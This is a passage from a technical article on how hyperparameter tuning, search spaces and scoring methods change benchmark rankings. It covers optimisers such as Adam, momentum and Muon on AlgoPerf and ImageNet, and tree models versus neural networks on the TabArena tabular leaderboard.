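m = β1 × previous m + (1 − β1) × g

v = β2 × previous v + (1 − β2) × g²

new parameter = old parameter − α × m / (√v + ε)

Adam also corrects its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, v, early in training, because both start from zero. Dividing by √v gives each parameter its own step size, so a parameter with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate, α, per step, whatever the gradient's size. The constant ε was added only to prevent division by zero, and most people leave it at 0.00000001.

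AdamW changes how weight decay works. With Adam, people usually add the penalty to the gradient, so the division by √v weakens it for parameters with large gradients. AdamW applies the penalty separately, with strength λ:

new parameter = old parameter − α × m / (√v + ε) − α × λ × old parameter

### How Adam can imitate momentum

If ε is much larger than √v, Adam divides every parameter's step by nearly the same number, so it no longer adapts the step size to each parameter. The table shows the step sizes for two parameters with steady gradients of 0.01 and 1.

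| Optimiser and settings | Step for gradient 0.01 | Step for gradient 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Momentum, η = 0.01, γ = 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Adam, α = 0.001, ε = 0.00000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Adam, α = 100, ε = 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

With the usual ε, Adam moves both parameters equally, but with the huge ε it takes the same steps as momentum. The match with momentum also holds when gradients change. When ε is very large, Adam's step is about (α / ε) × m, where α is its learning rate and m is its running average of gradients. If Adam's decay rate β1 equals the momentum coefficient γ, then m is (1 − γ) times u, momentum's running sum of gradients. Setting α to ε × η / (1 − γ) therefore makes Adam's step about η × u, which is the momentum step with learning rate η.

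*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) defines an inclusion relation between optimisers. Optimiser A includes optimiser B if, for any settings of B, some settings of A match every step B takes as closely as desired. Momentum includes SGD, since setting the momentum coefficient γ to 0 gives SGD exactly. Adam and the older RMSProp, which both divide by the size of recent gradients, include momentum. NAdam, a version of Adam that looks ahead along its momentum, includes Nesterov momentum, which also looks ahead but doesn't divide by gradient size.

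With perfect tuning, an optimiser can never do worse than one it includes, because it can always reproduce the other's updates. But nobody tunes perfectly, and someone searching near Adam's defaults would never try a learning rate of 100 with an ε of 1,000. At the time, most researchers thought the inclusion relation made little difference in practice.

### What happened when the search widened

Choi and colleagues tuned six optimisers on four tasks: training a small convolutional network on pictures of clothing, ResNet-32 on small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10), ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and a language model. They tuned the learning-rate schedule and, in nearly every case, all of each optimiser's own settings, allowing 50 or 100 trials depending on the task.

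No optimiser did worse, within the error bars, than any optimiser it includes as a special case, whether measured by validation error, test error or training speed. All six optimisers performed about equally on ResNet-32, but on the language model Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target. On ResNet-50, NAdam reached 77.1% accuracy with an ε of 9,475, while the best published result with ordinary augmentation, which used momentum, was 76.5%. The best values of ε across the four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude.

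These results seemed to contradict an influential paper, *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), in which Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues found that Adam gave worse validation accuracy than SGD on every deep-learning task they tried. They tuned the learning rate and its schedule but left Adam's other settings at their defaults. Choi and colleagues took the released code for one of these tasks, in which a VGG convolutional network classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, Adam and RMSProp again did worse than SGD and momentum. When they also tuned momentum's γ and the ε of Adam and RMSProp, all four optimisers reached almost the same test error. In their own version of the task, tuning the learning-rate schedule was enough to close the gap.

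The wider search removed that ranking but didn't reverse it. Rankings did reverse on two tasks from DeepOBS, a 2019 benchmark whose makers had tuned only the learning rate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Adam did worse than momentum when Choi and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, and better when they tuned everything. On a small language model trained on *War and Peace*, the same change moved SGD from slightly ahead of the other two to last.

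The VGG result is weaker evidence for Adam than it seems, because the final search used values of Adam's ε from a million to ten billion, and with values that large Adam is effectively momentum. The tie therefore shows that a tuned Adam can behave like momentum, not that adapting the step for each parameter works as well on this network. Wilson and colleagues' finding still holds for Adam with its default ε, which is how most people use it.

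### Naming an optimiser by its free settings

Choi and colleagues resolve the disagreement by defining an optimiser as an update rule together with the settings left free to tune. Under this definition, Adam with ε fixed at its default and Adam with ε tuned are different optimisers, so it is not a contradiction that the first loses to SGD on VGG and the second ties with it. Whether Adam is better than SGD therefore depends on which settings the search may change and over what ranges.

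Many earlier studies tried to be fair by giving every optimiser the same search ranges, but settings with similar names often aren't comparable because optimisers use them differently. SGD's learning rate multiplies the gradient, whereas Adam's is roughly the size of the step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Optimization Methods*, tuned the learning rate of 23 optimisers on the same vision transformer. The best value was 0.1 for SGD, 0.001 for AdamW and 0.0001 for Lion, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient. A shared range of 0.0001 to 0.01 would include AdamW's best value but not SGD's.

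The momentum settings also affect the two optimisers differently. For a steady gradient, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the steps of plain momentum ten times larger. The same change to β1 does not change Adam's steps, because m is an average of past gradients, not a sum. In this case, a search that tunes momentum but fixes the learning rate would also vary the step size for plain momentum, but not for Adam.

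Choi and colleagues gave each optimiser its own search ranges. They began with a broad search, then narrowed the ranges to where the good configurations lay. On ImageNet, the final search covered learning rates from 1 to 100 for SGD and from 0.01 to 1 for momentum. For Adam, they searched over the ratio of the learning rate to ε, since a larger ε generally needs a larger learning rate.

This is fairer than using equal ranges, but it hides some of the tuning effort. Fewer than 20 trials were often enough within the final ranges. That count excludes the broad first search and the years of experience behind the initial guesses, and Choi and colleagues accept that this effort is hard to quantify. NAdam's final range for ε on ImageNet was 1,000 to ten million, far above the default. Someone new to the problem could easily run 20 trials without finding that range.

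### AlgoPerf makes the search space part of the entry

AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, deals with the choice of search space by requiring entrants to submit one with their optimiser. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of AlgoPerf's first competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams.

For each of eight tasks, the organisers fix the model, the data, the loss, a target score on validation data and a time limit. The tasks include training ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, translation, speech recognition and reconstructing medical scans. Entrants supply the code that updates the parameters and can choose how to form batches, but they can't change the model. The batch size is the only setting they can choose separately for each task. Every entry runs on the same kind of machine.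 The organisers measure how long it takes to reach the target, so an optimiser that needs fewer steps gains nothing if each step takes correspondingly longer.

There are two sets of rules:

- **External tuning.** Entrants submit one search space for all the tasks, or a list of five configurations. The organisers draw five configurations for each task and keep the time of the one that reaches the target first. They repeat this five times with new seeds and use the median.
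- **Self-tuning.** Entrants get no outside search. Their code must use one configuration for every task or adjust its own settings while the clock runs. The time limit in the first competition was three times as long as under external tuning.

Under external tuning, a badly chosen search space hurts the entrant. If one configuration in eight is good, five random draws have only a 49% chance of including a good one, compared with 97% if half are good. Entrants therefore want narrow ranges, but the same ranges have to work for both a speech recogniser and an image classifier.

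On each task, the final score compares an entry's time with the fastest entry's time. The score rises with the share of tasks that an entry completes within 1.5 times the fastest time, twice the fastest time, and so on. An entry that misses the target on a task gets no credit for that task.

Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning. It multiplies gradients by matrices, so the step for one parameter also depends on the gradients of others in the same layer. On average it trained about 28% faster than the organisers' tuned baseline, NAdamW, which combines NAdam with AdamW's weight decay. It was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks but won because it did reasonably well on nearly all of them.

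Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning. It averages the parameters during training, so it doesn't need a schedule for lowering the learning rate. It was about 8% faster than the self-tuning baseline, which no other entry beat. Under the external rules, it would have come eighth. On the seven tasks that it and the external baseline both trained successfully, it was still about 10% faster, although the baseline had five configurations to choose from.

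Kasimbeg and colleagues checked how much these results depended on the rules. Removing a single task changed the winners in only one case. Scoring by average speed-up would have changed the results more. The entry CASPR Adaptive would have come third, despite having valid times on only four of the eight tasks, because this measure penalises missed targets so weakly.

### The 2026 results and easier targets

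*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 new self-tuning entries on newer hardware, with a language model as a ninth task. The table shows six of these entries, with the standard targets and with every target made 10% easier. JAX is an alternative to PyTorch.

| Entry | Score | Rank | Score, easier targets | Rank, easier targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
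| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 0.57 | 1 | 0.61 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, close to AdamW | 0.52 | 2 | 0.52 | 7 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 0.44 | 5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 0.42 | 6 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Muon (JAX) | 0.28 | 10 | 0.45 | 9 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.25 | 12 | 0.62 | 2 |

The second-placed entry shows that an optimiser's name can be a poor guide to what was tested. It was listed as AdEMAMix, which adds a slow average of past gradients to AdamW's fast one. But it phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, and the tasks last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the slow average was barely used. The entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. The entry that did use the slow average came twelfth.

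With easier targets, the real AdEMAMix rose to second and the near-AdamW version fell to seventh, reversing their order. Muon, which reshapes each layer's update so that a few directions don't dominate it, climbed from sixth to first when the targets were 12% easier, but was only fourth at 10%, so its first place depends on exactly how much the targets are eased. Easing the target by the same percentage also reduces training time much more on some tasks than on others. With a 10% easier target, one NAdamW entry needed about 5% of its original time on predicting advertisement clicks, but about 75% on the language model.

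The overall ranking is a poor guide to performance on image classification. No entry reached the ResNet-50 target of 77.4% accuracy within the time limit. Four entries, all using JAX, reached the vision transformer's target of 77.3%, but the overall winner was not one of them. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute the differences between the two versions of Schedule-Free AdamW to the speed of the libraries, and PyTorch entries did take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long per step on the transformer as the JAX baseline. But speed may not explain all of the difference, since the PyTorch versions levelled off at about 65% accuracy.

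The two Muon entries used the same update rule but different fixed settings. Moving the JAX entry's settings to PyTorch and dividing the work better among the processors raised the score from 0.28 to 0.31. Changing only the settings then raised it to 0.42. Most of the gap between sixth and tenth place therefore came from hyperparameters.

### What one shared configuration costs

Kasimbeg and colleagues measured the value of tuning separately for each task. They ran 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on all nine tasks, then compared the best single configuration for all nine with the best configuration for each task. A score of 1 on a task means reaching the target at the basic time limit, and 2 means reaching it in half that time.

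| Optimiser | Best shared configuration | Best for each task | Lost by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 34.5% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 38.6% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 53.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 58.5% |

Muon is clearly fastest when researchers can tune it for each task, while NAdamW is slightly ahead when they can't. Both results are equally correct, but the scores with per-task tuning are more relevant to a team that trains one kind of model repeatedly, and the scores without it are more relevant to a team that trains something new each week.

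The losses are probably somewhat overstated for every optimiser. Picking the best of 100 runs separately for each of nine tasks can select a lucky run each time, whereas the shared configuration has to do well on average across the tasks. But luck is unlikely to explain why Muon lost so much more than NAdamW.

DiLoCo, which takes a series of AdamW steps and then one larger step in their overall direction, looks the easiest to tune, but this may be mostly because its search space was much narrower. Only 1% of its configurations had an average score of 0.2 or less, compared with at least 70% for the other three optimisers, and it did best when the search allowed no more than five trials. However, its main learning rate varied by a factor of only about 3, compared with 500 for NAdamW and 10,000 for AdEMAMix. Searching such a narrow range around good values will produce few bad configurations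 with any optimiser.

### Speed-up claims in language-model training

Language-model pretraining has also suffered from weak baselines. Developers of new optimisers have often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed on a small model. When they tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for the largest models, which had 1.2 billion parameters. Using the same settings for every optimiser would again have been unfair, since the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Muon led with less training data, but Soap and Kron, which also multiply gradients by matrices, overtook it with more.

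### The optimiser can decide which architecture leads

AlgoPerf holds the model fixed and compares optimisers. Anyone ranking classifiers has the opposite problem, because the optimiser they choose may favour one of the architectures. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Backbone-Optimizer Coupling Bias in Visual Representation Learning*, trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 20 optimisers. Zhang and colleagues did much the same with 23 optimisers, and list DeiT-S as ViT-S. In both studies the transformer trained with DeiT's recipe and ResNet-50 with a version of A2, for 300 epochs each. These are some of the accuracies:

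| Optimiser | Li and colleagues: DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | Zhang and colleagues: ViT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.4 | 78.8 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| LARS | 73.2 | 79.7 | 70.5 | 79.1 |
| Adam | 78.4 | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| AdamW | 80.4 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| Lion | 78.8 | 78.9 | 80.3 | 78.6 |
| Adan | 80.8 | 79.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| Muon | not tested | not tested | 80.9 | 79.9 |

When both networks are trained with SGD, ResNet-50 beats the transformer by 3.5 points in one study and 5.0 in the other, but with AdamW the transformer leads by 0.5 and 0.9 points. Anyone who used only SGD, once the standard choice for ResNets, would have concluded that the transformer was far worse.

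ResNet-50 led under 14 of the 20 optimisers in Li and colleagues' study. In Zhang and colleagues' study of 23 optimisers, each network led under 11 and they tied under Adam, but after only 100 epochs ResNet-50 led under 20 of them. These counts are weak evidence of which network is better, because they include optimisers that few people would choose for either. Comparing each network under its own best optimiser is more useful. The transformer then leads by 0.9 points in the first study, where Adan was best for both, and by 1.0 in the second, where Muon was best for both.

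DeiT-S, a transformer, is much more sensitive than ResNet-50 to the choice of optimiser. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50's accuracy varied by 5 points across the 20 optimisers and DeiT-S's by almost 26. Even without AdaGrad, by far the worst optimiser for DeiT-S, the transformer's range was 9.5 points. An untuned or unlucky choice of optimiser therefore tends to favour ResNet-50, and a longer search can improve the transformer more.

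Li and colleagues call this dependence "backbone-optimizer coupling bias", where the backbone is the main part of the network. From a larger set of experiments on CIFAR-100, with 20 architectures and 20 optimisers, they conclude that older convolutional networks train well with SGD, while transformers and ConvNeXt need optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter. ConvNeXt is convolutional, so attention can't be the only reason. They suggest that the more complex building blocks of modern networks make training harder. That is plausible, but most of the networks they compare differ in several ways, so the cause remains uncertain.

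On ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored about a point higher with AdamW or Adan than with SGD, but using SGD lowered its score much less than it lowered the transformer's.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison favours the transformer, because they tried five learning rates per optimiser on ViT-S and reused the best one for ResNet-50 without tuning it again. Some of the transformer's smaller leads might therefore vanish if ResNet-50 had its own search. The transformer's large deficits under SGD and LARS are harder to dismiss, because they appeared despite this advantage. For SGD, LARS and several other optimisers, Zhang and colleagues also had to train ResNet-50 with a different loss, because training with A2's usual loss was unstable or failed. In Wightman and colleagues' experiments, a similar change lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only about 0.3 points, far less than the transformer's deficits.

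A wider search might still change the SGD results. Zhang and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, so in Choi and colleagues' terms they tested SGD with one free setting. The inclusion relation doesn't guarantee a change, because Adam can simulate momentum but not vice versa.

The two studies disagree most about Adan, an optimiser that combines look-ahead momentum with Adam's scaling. For the transformer, it ranked first of 20 optimisers in Li and colleagues' experiments and thirteenth of 23 in Zhang and colleagues'. The transformer's accuracy with Adan differed by 3.6 points between the studies, enough to change which architecture led. Since the network, the data and the number of epochs were the same, most of the difference probably comes from Adan's settings and the rest of the set-up. Knowing that both classifiers were trained with Adan is therefore not enough to predict which will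 rank first.

The optimiser also affects the ranking when researchers adapt a trained network to a new task. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and retrained them to locate objects in photographs. With AdamW, average precision was 43.4 for ConvNeXt-T, 41.8 for Swin-T and 37.1 for ResNet-50. With SGDP, a variant of SGD, it was 37.2 for Swin-T, 36.6 for ResNet-50 and 22.5 for ConvNeXt-T.

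## Trees and neural networks on tables, by default, tuned and ensembled

Tuning changes how decision trees and neural networks rank on tabular data, just as tuning more settings changed the rankings of optimisers. The rankings change again when researchers combine the configurations they have trained instead of keeping only the best one.

Tabular data come in rows and columns, like a spreadsheet. A bank's table might have a row for each customer and columns for age, income, occupation and past loans, which the classifier uses to predict whether the customer will repay. The columns mix numbers with categories, use different units and often have missing values. Neighbouring columns have no special relationship, unlike neighbouring pixels, so the assumptions built into image networks don't help.

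### How trees and networks learn from a table

A decision tree sorts rows with a series of questions, such as "is income above 30,000?", and makes a prediction at the end of each path. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, training each one to correct the errors that remain:

new prediction = old prediction + η × output of the next tree

η is again a learning rate. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used gradient boosting programs. A random forest instead trains its trees separately on random samples of the rows and averages their predictions.

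The basic neural network for tables is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each layer calculates weighted sums of all the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function. RealMLP is an MLP with many small improvements and carefully chosen default settings. TabM trains together 32 MLPs that share most of their parameters, and averages their predictions.

### A reversal between default and tuned settings

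Bagnall and Cawley, in *On the Use of Default Parameter Settings in the Empirical Evaluation*, give an unusually large example of tuning reversing a ranking. They compared two versions of the support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. The linear version draws straight boundaries, and the RBF version can draw curved ones. They used 121 data sets and averaged the accuracy on each over 30 random splits into training and test data.

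With the default settings of WEKA, a popular software package, the linear version was more accurate on 101 data sets and the RBF version on 12, and the linear version led by more than 12 points on average. After tuning, the RBF version was more accurate on 77 data sets and led by 2.8 points on average. Tuning added 16.5 points to the RBF version and 1.8 to the linear one, a difference of 14.7 points, which was larger than the linear version's original lead.

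Bagnall and Cawley tried 25 values of the linear version's one main setting and 625 combinations of the RBF version's two, and they accept that this larger search favours the RBF version. But an RBF machine with suitable settings can closely approximate a linear one, just as Adam can approximate momentum, so WEKA's defaults, not the method, must have caused its heavy defeat.

Bagnall and Cawley found a similar problem with rotation forest, which rotates the data differently before training each tree. With its usual default of only ten trees, it was about as accurate as the tuned RBF machine. With 50 or more, it was more accurate on about 65% of the data sets. They think this poor default is the main reason so few researchers use rotation forest.

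Their paper also tells an invented story, with real results, about a Muppet scientist who compares his new method with three established classifiers and sets all of their hyperparameters to 1. The "new method" was a simple neural network, which ranked first of the four when the other classifiers had these settings and last when they were tuned.

### The dispute up to 2024

Several large studies have compared trees and neural networks on tables. In 2022, Shwartz-Ziv and Armon argued that deep learning "is not all you need" for tables, and Grinsztajn and colleagues asked why tree-based models still did better. In 2023, McElfresh and colleagues ranked CatBoost first overall but found that the choice between trees and networks often mattered little. In 2024, Ye and colleagues compared models on 300 data sets, and Holzmüller and colleagues introduced RealMLP.

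*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) lists how much each study tuned its models and checks how many of that study's data sets met the paper's own standards, such as having a real prediction task and a random split that makes sense.

| Study | Configurations per model | Data sets | Data sets that met the standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shwartz-Ziv and Armon | 1,000 | 11 | 1 |
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | 400 | 47 | 12 |
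| McElfresh and colleagues | 30, within 10 hours | 196 | 13 |
| Ye and colleagues | 100 | 300 | 39 |
| Holzmüller and colleagues | 50 | 118 | 10 |

The largest tuning budget in the five studies is more than 30 times the smallest. All five chose configurations on a single validation set, and none examined ensembles of different configurations of the same model. A disagreement between two of these studies could therefore come from the models, the data or the search.

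### How TabArena trains and tests

TabArena is a benchmark with a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson and colleagues started with 1,053 data sets from 13 earlier studies and kept 51. Two of the researchers inspected the data sets by hand. They removed duplicates, artificial data, very small tables, data with restrictive licences and tables made from images, including at least 16 collections of handwritten digits or letters. The 51 data sets comprise 38 classification tasks and 13 regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number, so the main ranking isn't purely of classifiers.

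The first leaderboard had 16 models: six based on trees, five neural networks, three pretrained models and two simple baselines. The procedure for each data set is as follows:

1. Divide the rows into three parts, train on two and test on the third, and give each part a turn as the test set. Repeat this ten times for data sets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones, which makes 30 or 9 splits.
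2. For each split, train the model's default configuration and 200 random ones from a search space that the researchers mostly agreed with the model's developers.
3. Score each configuration by 8-fold cross-validation within the training rows. This produces eight trained copies of the configuration, and their average prediction is used on the test set.
4. Report the test score of the default, of the configuration with the best validation score, and of a weighted combination of configurations.

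The 51 data sets produce 816 splits, so a model with 201 configurations needs about 1.3 million training runs. The whole study trained about 25 million models and would have taken roughly 15 years on one machine.

TabArena scores classifiers by ROC AUC when there are two classes and by log loss (cross-entropy) when there are more, rather than by accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

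### How wins become Elo ratings

These scores have different scales, so TabArena converts them into Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. It compares every pair of entries on the same data, and the one with the lower error wins. It then chooses ratings that predict the observed wins as well as possible, using the formula

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

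If the ratings are equal, A's chance of winning is 50%. It rises to 64% if A is 100 points ahead and to 91%, or ten wins for every loss, if A is 400 points ahead. The formula uses only rating differences, so Erickson and colleagues fix the scale by giving the default random forest 1,000 points. They also recalculate the ratings on 100 random resamples to estimate their uncertainty.

An Elo rating counts wins but not their margins. It also depends on the other entries on the leaderboard, so ratings from different dates aren't directly comparable.

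### How post-hoc ensembling chooses its members

After the search, each model has 201 trained configurations. TabArena combines them with a greedy method that Caruana and colleagues published in 2004:

1. Start with the configuration that has the lowest validation error.
2. Try adding each configuration in turn to the average, including those already in it, and keep the addition that gives the lowest error.
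3. Repeat for a fixed number of steps or until the error stops falling.
4. Give each configuration a weight equal to its share of the picks.

Suppose three configurations give these probabilities to the correct answer on four validation examples. The error is the average squared distance from 1.

| Prediction | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
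| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.143 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.150 |
| Average of A and B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.133 |
| Average of A and C | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.109 |

The method picks A first. It then adds C, although C is the worst configuration by itself, because C is right about the example that A gets wrong. Adding A again lowers the error slightly further, to 0.108, and no fourth pick improves on that. A ends up with two thirds of the weight, C with one third and B with none.

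For two configurations with equal weights, this squared error follows an exact rule:

error of the average = average of the two errors − ¼ × average squared difference between their predictions

A and C have an average error of 0.138, and averaging their predictions removes 0.029 of it because they disagree. A and B have a lower average error, 0.134, but their predictions are so similar that averaging removes less than 0.001. A model therefore gains most from ensembling when its search produces configurations that are all fairly good but make different mistakes. The rule isn't exact for ROC AUC or log loss, but disagreement helps in a similar way.

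### The order in each regime

The table lists Elo ratings from the first leaderboard for six leading models and the random forest. Most of the 95% intervals extend 20 to 35 points either way.

| Model | Type | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | network | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM | network | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM | trees | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | trees | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
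| XGBoost | trees | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| ModernNCA | network | 1302 | 1404 | 1435 |
| Random forest | trees | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |

CatBoost ranks first with default settings and after tuning. When each model's configurations are ensembled, it drops to fourth, behind RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM.

Of the three reversals, RealMLP's is by far the clearest. It goes from 126 points behind CatBoost to 80 ahead, so CatBoost's chance of winning a comparison between the two falls from about 67% to 39%. CatBoost's lead over TabM and LightGBM after tuning is only 20 to 25 points, which is within the uncertainty, so those three were close to a tie.

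Tuning without ensembling also changes the ranking. LightGBM is the weakest of the six leading models with default settings and the third strongest after tuning, because it gains 244 points while CatBoost gains 43.

These gaps leave a lot of room for an unfair comparison. If a researcher ensembled one model and only tuned the others, RealMLP, TabM, LightGBM or CatBoost could each come first, depending on which one was ensembled, and even then the researcher could truthfully report that every model had 200 trials.

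### Why RealMLP gains so much more than CatBoost

Ensembling adds 220 points to RealMLP, 97 to TabM, 82 to LightGBM and 14 to CatBoost. The most likely explanation for these differences is that some models' configurations disagree more than others', though Erickson and colleagues don't report how much they disagree. Neural networks start from random parameters, and RealMLP's search varies the number and width of the layers, the amount of dropout and the learning rate, so two of its configurations can reach similar scores in quite different ways.

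LightGBM gains almost six times as much as CatBoost, so the difference isn't only between trees and networks. The two models' search spaces may partly explain the gap. LightGBM's trees can have from 2 to 200 leaves, use as few as 40% of the columns, and have splits chosen partly at random. CatBoost's search varies the depth only from 4 to 8 levels and always keeps at least 85% of the columns at each level. Tuning also improves CatBoost only slightly over its default, which suggests that its configurations behave similarly. A wider search space might therefore produce more varied CatBoost models and a larger gain.

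Averaging also makes a lucky validation score matter less, because the result no longer depends on a single configuration.

### What a single validation set does to the ranking

Even TabArena's "tuned" results include some ensembling, because cross-validation trains eight copies of each configuration and averages their predictions. Erickson and colleagues used their stored results to simulate the more common method, holdout validation, which sets aside one part of the training rows and trains a single copy. Every model did much worse with holdout validation, and the ranking shifted in favour of models that already average many predictions internally.

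Comparing TabM with RealMLP shows why this would happen. A single trained copy of TabM already averages 32 networks, so averaging eight copies adds relatively little. A single RealMLP does no such averaging, so it gains more from the eight copies. Holdout validation doesn't average eight copies of either model, which hurts RealMLP more. Most of the earlier studies used holdout validation, so they probably underestimated plain neural networks in particular.

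Erickson and colleagues call this a fallacy, which is fair if the aim is to find each model's best performance. The holdout results are still more informative for someone who can train and store only one copy of a model.

### Pretrained models and missing data sets

The developers of a pretrained tabular model train a network on millions of tables, usually artificial ones generated from random systems of causes and effects. They hide some of the labels in each table and train the network to predict them from the other rows. When a user supplies a real table, the network uses the labelled rows to predict the missing labels, without further training.

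Early versions handled only fairly small tables. TabPFNv2 accepted up to 10,000 training rows, 500 columns and 10 classes, so it could run on 33 of TabArena's 51 data sets. TabICL handled only classification but accepted up to 100,000 rows, so it could run on 36.

TabPFNv2's rank depends on how the data sets for which it has no results are treated. On the 33 data sets that suit it, TabPFNv2 beat the other models by a large margin. For the full leaderboard, Erickson and colleagues replaced its 18 missing results with those of the default random forest. With tuning and ensembling, TabPFNv2 then had an Elo rating of 1414 and ranked seventh among the models. It still had the best result on 11 data sets, more than any other entry.

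Both figures are correct. The restricted ranking is useful to someone whose table fits the limits, but it doesn't show that TabPFNv2 is the best model for tables in general. The full ranking penalises TabPFNv2 for its limits, perhaps too heavily, since a user with a larger table would probably choose CatBoost over an untuned random forest.

### Objections to the protocol

On the first leaderboard, predicting 1,000 rows took 0.08 seconds with tuned CatBoost and 10.3 seconds with ensembled RealMLP, almost 130 times as long. For a bank that checks millions of transactions, the slower prediction could matter more than the higher rating. Erickson and colleagues accept this trade-off and publish the times, but they argue that a ranking of peak performance needs ensembling.

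RealMLP's full search also took more computing time, about 6,600 seconds per 1,000 training rows compared with 417 for LightGBM. In the same time, LightGBM could have tried about 16 times as many configurations. The networks' success therefore depends on much longer searches.

Every model has one fixed set of 200 randomly drawn configurations, so the results don't show how much another draw would change a model's rating, or whether a more efficient search method would favour a different model. The fixed set does let other researchers reuse the stored predictions to simulate new ensembles without retraining any models.

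**Time limits and hardware.** Each configuration has an hour to train on one split. Fewer than 1% of configurations reached this limit on the hardware used for the leaderboard. On CPUs, the limit would have stopped about 16% of TabM and ModernNCA runs early, so Erickson and colleagues ran both on GPUs. They also found that one tree-based model, EBM, did not enforce the limit, which may have helped it slightly.

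Experts often add useful columns to a table, such as the ratio of debt to income. TabArena leaves out this feature engineering and acknowledges that it could change the ranking. A tree needs many splits to approximate a ratio, so an added column might help trees more than networks, but TabArena does not test this.

**Conflicts of interest.** Several of TabArena's developers also build models on its leaderboard, including RealMLP, TabICL and TabPFNv2, and they declare this in the paper. The overlap has since grown, as five of TabArena's seven original authors are listed as contributors to *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new commercial model from the company Prior Labs. Outsiders can check the results using public code and stored predictions, but the developers still influence which data sets and metrics count. Models from rival teams have since taken the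 top places for classification, which is some reassurance.

### What one rating can hide

Summarizing the same results in a different way can reverse a ranking. TabArena also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best model's error on a data set is lower than a given model's, averaged over all the data sets. Lower is better. Ensembled LightGBM has a higher Elo rating than ensembled CatBoost, 1532 to 1489, but a worse improvability, 8.3% to 7.6%. LightGBM evidently wins more often but loses by larger margins.

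Improvability can also mislead when errors are tiny, because a tiny difference can then be a large percentage of the error. On the September 2026 leaderboard, the pretrained model TabFM has better improvability than TabPFN-3.5 but a lower Elo rating. Jäger and colleagues trace most of TabFM's advantage in improvability to two data sets on which both models are nearly perfect, with a ROC AUC above 0.997.

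Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) make a broader objection in *Lost in Aggregation*. They added an imaginary model to TabArena that finished sixth on every data set, and it came first in the Elo ranking. Another imaginary model finished first on more than half of the data sets and last on the rest, and it missed the top ten on four of the five summary measures. Elo therefore rewards avoiding bad results much more than being the best choice on some tables.

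To find models with special strengths, they counted the data sets on which one model was significantly better than all the others. Nine of 27 models, including CatBoost, met this test at least once. RealMLP, which had led the first leaderboard, never did. It was level with the best model on only two data sets, but it rarely did badly.

The test may also count some chance differences as significant, because its repeated splits share many rows. A model can lose its special status under the test as soon as someone submits a close copy of it. But the criticism of Elo doesn't depend on the test. A user who can try several models on a table may also want to include CatBoost, whatever its overall rank.

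Bagnall and Cawley had found that knowing the overall winner helps little in choosing a classifier for a single table. Rotation forest was significantly better than the tuned SVM across their data sets, but always choosing it would have been right only 52% of the time. Choosing by cross-validation on the training rows was right 64% of the time.

### The same models in September 2026

The September 2026 results of Jäger and colleagues include a separate ranking for TabArena's 38 classification data sets:

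| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1230 | 1390 | 1461 |
| LightGBM | 1182 | 1370 | 1411 |
| CatBoost | 1372 | 1386 | 1395 |
| XGBoost | 1220 | 1334 | 1359 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1845 | | |

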